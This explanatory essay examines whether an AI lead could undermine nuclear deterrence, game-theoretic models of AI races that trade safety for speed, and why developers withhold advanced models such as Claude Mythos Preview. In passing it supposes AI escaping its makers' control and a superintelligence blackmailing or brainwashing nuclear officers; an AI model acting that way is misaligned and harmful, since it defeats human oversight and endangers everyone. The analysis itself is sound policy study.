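The losses a leader would accept determine how close to perfect a strike on a rival's nuclear weapons must be. Most academic specialists think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, since the remaining 10 per cent could still devastate the United States. American policy has long put more weight on limiting the damage, on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. AI is more likely to help limit damage than to make a perfect strike possible. Even a partial improvement might make a country's threats more believable in a crisis, though it wouldn't make a nuclear war safe to start.

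Patell and Guest cite forthcoming work by Coates, who concludes that powerful AI alone would probably not give a state a decisive strategic advantage. The state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could bear, which requires several demanding technical conditions to hold together. It would then have to keep that position indefinitely while its rivals looked for new ways to threaten it.

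### Cutting communications and stopping missiles

An attacker that couldn't destroy a rival's nuclear weapons might try to prevent anyone from ordering their use. Winter-Levy considers AI-assisted hacking the most plausible way to do this, and the hardest to assess, because governments keep the details of their nuclear command networks secret. The United States has more than 150 separate systems for nuclear command and communications. Some command bunkers in China, Russia and the United States are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit.

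Fearon's main remedy is to isolate the systems rigorously from outside networks. Where they must use radio, states could combine strong encryption with random codes on paper that only the sender and receiver hold. He also points out that an attack would disable communications only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the links came back.

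Cutting the links between leaders and their nuclear forces may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if the leadership was gone.

Missile defence has a different weakness, which is that adding to an attack usually costs less than adding to a defence. Warheads travel at up to 20 times the speed of sound and can arrive within half an hour, surrounded by decoys. Winter-Levy mentioned American plans that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could help tell warheads from decoys and design better interceptors, but an opponent could respond with more decoys or with missiles that change course in flight.

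Even a perfect missile defence would stop only missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can travel thousands of miles. Fearon also suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear bombs into a rival's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

Some of these countermeasures would make accidents more likely. Launchers that drive faster crash more often, and a state that fears losing its communications may let junior officers decide when to fire. Deterrence could therefore survive advances in AI but become more dangerous than it is now.

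### Whether cheaper research could tip the balance

The strongest challenge to Fearon's view comes from Pimpale (2026), whose *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive. The attacker must prevent the rival from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept any surviving missiles, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leader could then afford dense networks of radar satellites, underwater drones to follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space. More accurate missiles could carry smaller warheads, which might reduce the deaths from a strike from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the taboo.

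In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so defence costs ten times as much as attack. If AI cut the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, defence would be cheaper. But that would take a hundredfold fall in cost, and the tenfold fall that Pimpale forecasts would only make the two equal.

His evidence supports a smaller fall in costs. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines, research and administration make up between about half and two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. AI could also make components and some factory work cheaper, which might lower costs further, but the accounts don't show that it would.

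The argument also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. A rival that developed similar AI a year later would soon get most of the same savings, while the leader would need several years to build and launch its satellites and interceptors. Pimpale's scenario therefore requires either a lead of several years or AI that speeds up construction as well as research.

A paper from OpenAI considers a similar possibility for submarines. If AI sped up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, the field would make a century's worth of ordinary progress by 2040, before the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class missile submarines had made its first deployment. The tenfold figure is an assumption, but the example shows how an expensive weapon could be out of date before it entered service.

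Whether deterrence survives depends on whether the defender can respond faster than the attacker progresses. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid AI progress could leave a state dangerously exposed until it adapts. The greatest danger may come from improvements that rivals cannot see. A state would notice millions of new sensors in the ocean, but it might not notice that an enemy's AI system had become much better at interpreting existing data. The attacker's forces would still need time to test the system and change their plans, which gives the defender some protection.

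### Inventions that nobody can foresee

The argument that an AI lead would not bring dominance relies on current knowledge of submarines, satellites and missiles. A superintelligent AI might find a method that no analyst today can imagine. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang include such "unknown unknowns" in their list of possible superweapons, and Aschenbrenner mentions the possibility of deactivating all nuclear weapons remotely.

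Fearon calls this kind of reasoning "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules as they go along. In his example, if AI can hack a nuclear command system, the defender can disconnect the system from outside networks. But if AI can then blackmail or brainwash the officers who run it, or the country's leaders, no defence is left.

Fearon argues that if AI can do anything physics allows, there is no way to compare policies. The only rational course would be to destroy all advanced AI work everywhere at once. Racing to get such powers first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with them.

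This is a good reason not to base a policy on unlimited powers, but it does not show that surprising inventions are impossible. Fearon suggests some limits that would apply even to superintelligence. It could not break the laws of physics, predict a random choice without the necessary information, or forecast a complicated war precisely. It would also depend on many people and organisations to turn a design into working equipment. He allows one exception, highly effective mind control, if one side could use it before the other. These limits make it much less likely that one invention would defeat every kind of deterrent at once, though they leave room for a breakthrough in one area, such as tracking submarines.

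### Growth, and dominance short of nuclear war

A country might also come to dominate others economically without a dramatic invention. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two economies that compete in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they own. In some simulations the technology spreads and the follower catches up. In others the leader's advantage grows because wider use teaches it how to improve its AI and the profits buy more chips. A small lead can then become extreme even if AI never improves itself. The follower has the best chance of preventing this if it acts while the gap is small.

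Sytsma assumes that AGI works reliably and can completely replace human workers, and uses very wide ranges for the unknown quantities. The model shows that lasting economic dominance is possible, but not how likely it is.

It is also unclear what a dominant economy could make others do. If two economies started out equal and one grew by 30 per cent a year while the other grew by 3 per cent, the first would be about ten times as large after ten years. The American economy is almost 15 times as large as Russia's and almost 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States struggles to get its way with either country on matters that country cares about.

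Dominance below the nuclear level, however, is much more plausible than a strategic monopoly. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and Fearon's argument applies to them only if a nuclear ally is willing to take risks for them. A leader in AI might be able to dominate many of these countries, and might also win limited conflicts with nuclear powers. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, and that a one-sided ability to shut down an enemy's military networks could be very powerful for a time.

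Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that losing the race is much less frightening if the winner can't dominate everyone else, because the losers may eventually catch up. A government that expects to lose only influence has less reason to take desperate risks than one that expects to lose its independence.

### From capability to power

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published in August, takes a broader view of how AGI could change the balance between the United States and China. It proposes five mechanisms:

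1. Faster economic growth and greater productive capacity.
2. Greater influence over the world's information.
3. New military capabilities.
4. Large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI pursues goals its makers did not intend or escapes their control.
5. Political effects that follow from the other changes.

AI's effects on military strength, the economy and control of information could each weaken a country as well as strengthen it. A government that deployed AI quickly might gain a military advantage and then lose control of the system that provided it. Rapid automation could make a country richer while dividing its society. Governments also have difficulty using influence over information to make people obey. Fearon expects AI-driven propaganda to spread distrust more easily than it unites people behind one government's message.

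CNAS finds that AGI would not automatically make the country that built it geopolitically dominant. The country would have to apply it to particular tasks and get them done more cheaply or better than the alternatives could, which would sometimes not work.

A country may also decide not to use its power. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but it did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to ethical and political limits, including the belief that the American public would not tolerate such an attack. Even when the United States used its superior technology, in Vietnam and against the Taliban in Afghanistan, it fought for years and lost to opponents who had no nuclear weapons.

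## Models of why rivals speed up and cut safety

A country that doubts AI would let anyone dominate may still hurry to develop it, for fear of losing something to a rival that does so first. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when such fears lead rivals to take risks that all of them would rather avoid. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own, even if the result is bad for everyone.

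Four models cover much of the debate about AI. All include a prize for being first and a disaster that would harm winners and losers alike, but they lead to different conclusions about whether fear of the disaster can slow the race.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents the earliest of the four models. In it, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

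A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Losing to a team whose AI works safely is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to a maximum, µ. A team gains at most one point by dropping all its precautions, which matters less if µ is 10 than if it is 1.

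Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(en), so every team chooses that safety level, or complete safety if µ is at least en.

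The equilibrium changes when teams know more:

- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Stronger teams can afford more precautions.
- If every team knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins with a safety level of Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its margin over the second-strongest team.

Two bitter rivals, with e = 1 and µ = 2, might have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3. If each knows only its own capability, they choose safety levels of 0.75 and 0.65, and the stronger team wins with a 25 per cent chance of disaster. If they know each other's capabilities, the stronger team cuts its safety to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. The weaker team thinks losing is no better than a disaster, so it would give up almost all precautions to win. To stay ahead, the stronger team must cut its own safety until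 its rival could only draw level by abandoning precautions altogether.

If the teams' capabilities are far apart, however, knowing them reduces the risk. With capabilities of 1.5 and 0.3, the stronger team can take every precaution and still win, so it takes no risks if it knows this.

The table shows the chance of disaster averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might have, worked out from the paper's formulas.

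| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, and adding teams usually makes it more dangerous. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the circumstances, as the bottom row shows.

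### Why knowing a rival's strength can raise the danger

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, the winner takes large risks whenever its closest rival is nearly as strong, which is more common than every team being weak. With two bitter rivals and µ = 10, the average chance of disaster is about 1 per cent if capabilities are private and 10 per cent if they are public.

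This result depends on the team with the highest score always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to the model, so that the team with the lower score sometimes wins. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. In their main example, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if an advantage of 0.1 gives a team at least a 65 per cent chance of winning. In less decisive races, a team gains little by cutting corners against a close rival, and public knowledge makes the race safer because some teams learn that they are too far apart for cutting corners to be worthwhile.

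They illustrate both effects with the Cold War. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that the two countries were closely matched, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed American satellite project. In the race to build long-range missiles, the harm came from ignorance. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, but by 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. These cases fit the model only loosely, since building more missiles is different from building them less safely.

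The leading American AI companies are within months of one another. If a small lead were enough to win, learning exactly how close they were could make them less careful.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models competing AI companies and finds that they would slow down if each published its discoveries immediately, because none could then get ahead. Real releases come late and leave things out, so they would slow companies down less.

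### The prisoner's dilemma and how it can end

Two mathematicians at RAND, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray. Yet both would have done better if both had stayed silent.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, ask when an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. They define AGI as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically and militarily important tasks. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI. It receives a payoff of A, and the other receives a smaller payoff, B.

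If the countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the shared danger.

The table gives the payoff to one country, first in general and then for A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25.

| What the countries do | Payoff | If c = 1 | If c = 3 |
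|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 |
| This country accelerates alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 7 | 5 |
| The rival accelerates alone | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5 | 3 |

When c is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, whether its rival keeps to the baseline (a payoff of 7 instead of 6) or accelerates (5 instead of 3). Both therefore accelerate and get 5 each, though they would each have got 6 if both had kept to the baseline.

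When c is 3, a country gets 5 if it accelerates alone and 6 if both hold back, so neither wants to accelerate first. The dilemma ends when c exceeds the gain a country expects from accelerating alone, (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 2 in this example.

A race is still possible. If a country expects its rival to accelerate, it should accelerate too, because it will be harmed either way. This is a coordination game in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria. Mutual restraint is better for both countries, but each needs good reason to believe the other will hold back.

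That conclusion depends on the assumption that once one country speeds up, a second country's haste adds no danger. If the second country's haste added more than 2 to the danger in this example, it would do better to hold back even while its rival sped up. Abraham and colleagues mention this assumption as a limitation. They also assume that both governments agree about the sizes of the prize and the danger, which seems unlikely for the United States and China.

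In another version of the model, the countries choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds. They earn something from lesser advances until AGI arrives, which could happen in any round. If c is 1 and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable only if it earns a country at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 per cent, restraint must earn at least 1 more. So restraint becomes harder to maintain as AGI gets closer, and it isn't obvious that restraint would earn more, since faster development usually gives a country better products to sell. Each country could also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other ever did, but that only works if they can detect a breach.

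### A race that a worse disaster would not slow

Abraham and colleagues find that a large enough shared cost can make restraint stable. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that once a race is under way, the size of the disaster makes no difference. Tan uses "preemption" as economists do, to mean moving first to beat a rival, not using force.

Two countries are racing in continuous time, which means that either can deploy AGI at any moment. Deployment costs I. The AI is safe with probability π, which rises as the countries spend longer on safety research. If it is safe, it is worth V, of which the follower receives a share, S. If it is not, each country suffers a loss of D. The expected payoffs are:

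- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a country leads or follows, so it cancels out when the country compares the two. Leading is better when V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π).

With I = 1, π = 0.5, S = 0 and D = 10, a country prefers leading to following once V exceeds 2. But the leader expects to gain from deployment only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which is 12. Tan calls the range between 2 and 12 the "suicide region", because countries deploy there even though they expect to lose by it. If V is 4, for example, the leader expects −4 and the follower −5. Raising D to 100 moves the region's upper limit to 102 but leaves the lower limit at 2.

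Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A country considering a first strike can survive by waiting if its rival is also deterred, so waiting is worth about 0. Only attacking risks disaster, in the form of devastating retaliation, so the prize must exceed (I + (1 − π)D)/π to justify a strike, where π is now the chance of disarming the rival. With the same numbers, the threshold is 12 when D is 10 and 102 when D is 100. The threat of worse retaliation therefore discourages an attack, whereas the threat of a worse AI disaster doesn't affect who deploys.

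The difference comes from Tan's assumption that a follower faces the full risk of disaster because its rival will deploy anyway, just as dangerously. If both countries could wait, each would get 0, which is better than −4, and neither would gain by deploying alone, so this would be the coordination game again. Tan acknowledges the difference, and says that the RAND model describes countries deciding whether to start a race, whereas his describes a race in which the rival is already accelerating. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a rival would go ahead regardless. The severity of the disaster gives a government no reason to hold back if it is sure its rival would go ahead, but a very good reason if it has some doubt, and that reason gets stronger as D grows.

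The result also depends on the winner taking nearly all the value. In the example, if the follower kept 40 per cent of the value, the point at which countries start to deploy would rise from 2 to 10. With an equal split, neither country would ever deploy just to be first.

Greater fear of disaster can speed up the race if each country thinks its own AI would be safer. Suppose a country gives itself a 50 per cent chance of deploying safely and its rival only 40 per cent. Going first then reduces the risk of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth 1 when D is 10. That covers the cost of deployment, so the country would deploy even an AI that was worth nothing to it. Tan sees this reasoning in how Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman have justified building advanced AI themselves.

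Tan also predicts that a limited AI accident, often called a warning shot, would not slow the race by itself, because it would change only the countries' estimate of D. But an accident might also make each government think the other was less likely to go ahead, and that belief matters a great deal to its own decision.

### When self-interest favours a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when a state would choose to stop developing superintelligence for its own benefit. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins by racing is assumed to have a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster, while one that wins after pausing has none. Without a disaster, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, so the winner takes everything if W is 1. In a disaster, both states get −C.

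Who is likely to win also depends on the capability gap between the states and on technological uncertainty, σ. The higher σ is, the less a capability gap or a burst of speed affects the result.

Racing is the only equilibrium when C is low. Above a certain level, a state prefers to pause if its rival also pauses, though it would still race against a rival that raced. Above a higher level, it prefers to pause whatever its rival does. For two equally capable states, the paper's formulas give these levels:

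| Conditions | A mutual pause is stable if C exceeds | Pausing is best whatever the rival does if C exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

When the winner takes everything, C is the harm of a disaster divided by the benefit of winning, both measured relative to defeat. At C = 1.6, a state considers the harm 1.6 times as large as the benefit. A government that took human extinction seriously would surely set C much higher. If there is more uncertainty or the prize is smaller, a pause becomes attractive at a lower C, because racing achieves less.

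A capability gap gives the two states different interests. Suppose that W is 1, σ is 0.1, and the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both make the same choice. Once C exceeds about 1.4, the leader prefers to pause whatever the laggard does, but the laggard keeps racing until C exceeds 3.6, because taking risks is its best hope of winning.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who had fallen behind in a simple race game were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. Governments have more at stake and more advisers than volunteers in an experiment, so this is only modest evidence about states. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states, suggests that a laggard's willingness to take risks depends heavily on how hostile and capable it is. In the model, a weak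 or moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

The model makes a moratorium look easier than it would be, for two reasons. First, a state that pauses in the model can still win, so the choice is between developing superintelligence slowly and safely or quickly and dangerously. A true moratorium would require both states to give up the prize for as long as it lasted. Second, the model assumes a 15 per cent risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. If a government thought the risk was only 1 per cent and racing still brought the same gain in speed, C would have to exceed about 38, instead of 1.6, before a mutual pause became stable.

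A government's beliefs about the danger may therefore decide whether it pauses. Roussel and colleagues think that fear of losing control is growing, and cite warnings from leading researchers and government AI safety institutes, and a 2023 poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said that AI threatened humanity. Two of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe. The warnings and the poll show that more people are worried, but not that any government considers the danger great enough to give up a lead.

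### What would make rivals slow down

Each of the four models has its own measure of how much better it is to win than to lose safely: enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model, A − B in RAND's, the follower's share in Tan's, and W in Roussel and colleagues'. In all four, rivals race less when winning matters less. In one version of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoff table, a state gains nothing by racing against a restrained rival, because it gets 3, no more than if both held back.

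The models differ more in how they treat shared disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume it is never worse than defeat by a bitter enemy. Abraham and colleagues, and Roussel and colleagues, allow it to be worse and find that rivals may then hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar result for two companies that choose their speed from moment to moment while safety research advances steadily. In that model, when the risk of disaster is low, racing is an equilibrium and a lasting joint slowdown is not. Rivals in Tan's model do not hold back, because he assumes that a country cannot reduce the danger by waiting.

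Gan estimates the effect for companies. In the model, three competing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe along the way. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4 per cent. Gan attributes about 65 per cent of the extra risk to competition for commercial leadership, and the rest to each lab ignoring the harm it might do to the others.

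These figures illustrate the incentives and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs' speed would match the scenario. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 per cent, the contest would explain only 44 per cent of the extra risk. Still, a rule that does not change the contest would probably do little to slow the race. In September 2026 six companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord committing them to safety controls and audits but setting no limit on speed.

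### What the models leave out

No player in the four models can choose to hide its progress. Armstrong and colleagues compare races with public capabilities to races with private ones, but the teams cannot choose between the two, mislead each other or spy. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave those choices to future research.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that earn money from their technology, where every advance adds to the risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits for good. If each can see at once when the other stops, and each is sure that the other is rational, they stop racing at some point. If they have little confidence in each other's rationality, they race until disaster is certain, even though they can still see each other. Gan reports that hidden capabilities also make a slowdown harder to sustain. Openness may therefore be essential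 for rivals trying to stop together, though it may be dangerous when they can only speed up, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

The four models also leave out attack, so a player that is about to lose can take more risks with its own AI but can't damage its rival's. The closest case is in Tan's discussion of monitoring, where a lagging country learns that its rival is about to finish and rushes to deploy an unsafe system first. Most analysis of whether a state would use force relies instead on the bargaining model of war, an account of why states fight when a deal would leave both better off.

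The possibility of attack changes the value of a lead. In a game by Patell and Guest, one state is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and its rival must decide beforehand whether to start a preventive conflict. Because the rival doesn't know whether the leader would exploit its advantage, the leader has a reason to show restraint that it wouldn't have in a pure race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which defecting means sabotaging the other country. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. Powerful new weapons and the option of striking first make the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse or the spread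 of the technology to others.

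## Why companies and governments keep AI advances secret

Unlike the players in the race models, real developers can hide their progress. A company that has trained a better model can release it to everyone, offer it to a few customers, or use it only internally.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI system inside its own organisation before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Almost every model is deployed internally for a time, because developers test models before selling them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025) found that the governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition, which includes models already on sale if the developer uses them for sensitive work, such as writing training code. The models that outsiders cannot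 use matter most for questions about secrecy.

### What a company gains by releasing a model or holding it back

The main gain from releasing a model is revenue, which pays for the chips that train the next one. Todd found that the combined revenue of the frontier companies he tracks grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. A company can also use its products to persuade investors that it is ahead, and users find faults that its testers missed.

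Recruitment is another reason to be open. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for a responsible practice. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and thinks this makes those companies copy it.

Releasing a model also has disadvantages. Rivals can distil it or use it in their own research, and criminals can misuse it. The company also can't run experiments on the chips that serve customers. A company that holds a model back avoids these problems, and its rivals don't know that they need to respond.

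A withheld model can speed up the company's own research. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview, which the company did not put on general sale, made them four times as productive on average, according to Charnock and colleagues. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, estimates that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much compute as a member of the public can use.

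An example with invented figures shows how the balance between revenue and lead time can shift. Suppose a general release would earn a company $12 billion over six months but shorten its lead by two months, because rivals would learn from the model. Selling only to chosen customers would earn $8 billion and shorten the lead by half a month. Keeping the model for internal use would earn nothing and leave the lead unchanged. The table shows the net gain from each choice, in billions of dollars.

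| Value of one month's lead | General release | Chosen customers | Internal use only |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10 | 7.5 | 0 |
| $3 billion | 6 | 6.5 | 0 |
| $9 billion | −6 | 3.5 | 0 |
| $20 billion | −28 | −2 | 0 |

General release is best when a month's lead is worth less than about $2.7 billion, and keeping the model internal is best when that lead is worth more than $16 billion. As AI speeds up research, each month of lead contains more progress and is probably worth more, so the incentive for secrecy grows.

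The example leaves out two reasons to release a model. Revenue buys compute, which can lengthen a lead. And if a rival releases an equally good model, the company that held back loses both the customers and its exclusive advantage. Secrecy is therefore most useful to a company that knows it is well ahead. The leading American companies still sell very strong models, which suggests that they still gain more from sales than from exclusive use. However, a company in the middle rows of the table would also have good reason to offer its best model to only a few customers.

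### From open publication to closed methods

The founders of OpenAI, which began in 2015, expected it to become less open. In January 2016 its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Elon Musk and others that it would make sense to share less as the company got closer to building AI. He thought sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI published the email in 2024 during a legal dispute with Musk.

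In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version. It feared people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had little competitive reason to hold GPT-2 back, since it had no product to protect and had published a paper describing the method. Two graduate students built a similar model before the full version came out. The announcement did bring OpenAI a lot of publicity.

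When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it sold access to the model but kept its size, training data, hardware and training method secret. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later.

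Keeping GPT-4's method secret could protect the public, mainly by making it harder for others to build similar models without safeguards, but that would also protect OpenAI's business from competitors. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022, and its staff used it for programming, sales and customer support before the public knew what it could do.

### How openness spreads benefits and tightens the race

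In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom asked whether such secrecy is good for the world. He used "openness" mostly to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing algorithms and ideas freely. He separately considered openness about safety methods, capabilities and an organisation's goals, because their effects may differ.

Bostrom thought openness was mostly beneficial in the short run. Once someone has written a program or discovered an algorithm, others can use it at very little cost, so publication spreads the benefits widely.

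Companies also have selfish reasons to publish. Copying an idea takes time, so its inventor keeps a head start even if the idea is free to everyone. The inventor may also own something that the idea makes more valuable. For example, a mining company with difficult ore deposits profits from a better way to extract ore. Talented young researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publishing builds their reputations.

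The long-run danger of sharing advances is a closer race. If everyone has the same algorithms, teams will differ mainly in compute and data, so more of them will be near the front. Bostrom gives the example of an advanced AI that needs six months of safety work after the rest of the system is finished. A team with a year's lead can do that work and still come first, but in a close race, a team that stops to do it may lose its lead to a less careful one. With many competitors, at least one will probably skip the safety work.

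Safety measures that weaken the AI have the same problem. If a safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a team with a large lead could use it without falling behind.

A close race also has the advantage that one small group is less likely to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, which Musk gave as a reason for founding OpenAI. Openness could also affect which kind of group wins. If compute is scarce, sharing algorithms favours governments and large companies, which can buy the most chips. If compute is plentiful and only one idea is missing, openness could let a small team add that idea to everyone else's work.

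Bostrom concludes that openness about safety methods and goals is probably good, but that openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could make the race more dangerous. He favours partial openness that would let outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise a project's plans.

Bostrom's argument shows how secrecy could give the leader time to be cautious, but not that the leader would be cautious. Secrecy about methods since 2023 has also not given any company a long lead. In April 2026 the four leading American companies were within about four months of one another, too close for any of them to stop for Bostrom's six months and stay ahead. They might have been even closer if they had published everything.

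### Unreleased models and the case of Claude Mythos

By 2026 developers were announcing results from models that nobody outside their companies could use. In October an internal Anthropic model disproved two standard assumptions about how long certain computations must take, according to a note by Virginia Vassilevska Williams, one of the two computer scientists who wrote up the result. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) that papers dated 4 December presented an internal OpenAI model's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology.

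Proofs suit this kind of announcement because mathematicians can check them without using the model. The company can impress investors and recruits while giving rivals far too little text for distillation. The proofs themselves are not dangerous, so any safety reason for withholding the models would have to concern their other abilities. The models may also have been unfinished, though outsiders cannot tell whether they were.

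Anthropic gave much more detailed reasons for restricting Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 it offered the model only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in widely used software. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it expected such abilities to spread to less careful people before long. Anthropic also published a 244-page description of the model, its first for a model it was not selling commercially, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

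This is an example of staged access, in which a developer gives a model first to people it trusts and widens access later. WaveSpeed, a company that sells access to AI models, reports that the partners included Google and Microsoft, which develop rival models. This supports Anthropic's safety explanation, because a company that mainly wanted to keep the model from competitors would be unlikely to give it to Google.

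But Anthropic itself still benefited from Mythos, which its staff had used widely in the later stages of development. The restriction reduced Anthropic's sales but left it with a research tool that most of its competitors lacked, so in this respect the cautious choice also served its own interests.

On 9 June Anthropic widened access by releasing Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months earlier the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic gave a version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and infrastructure.

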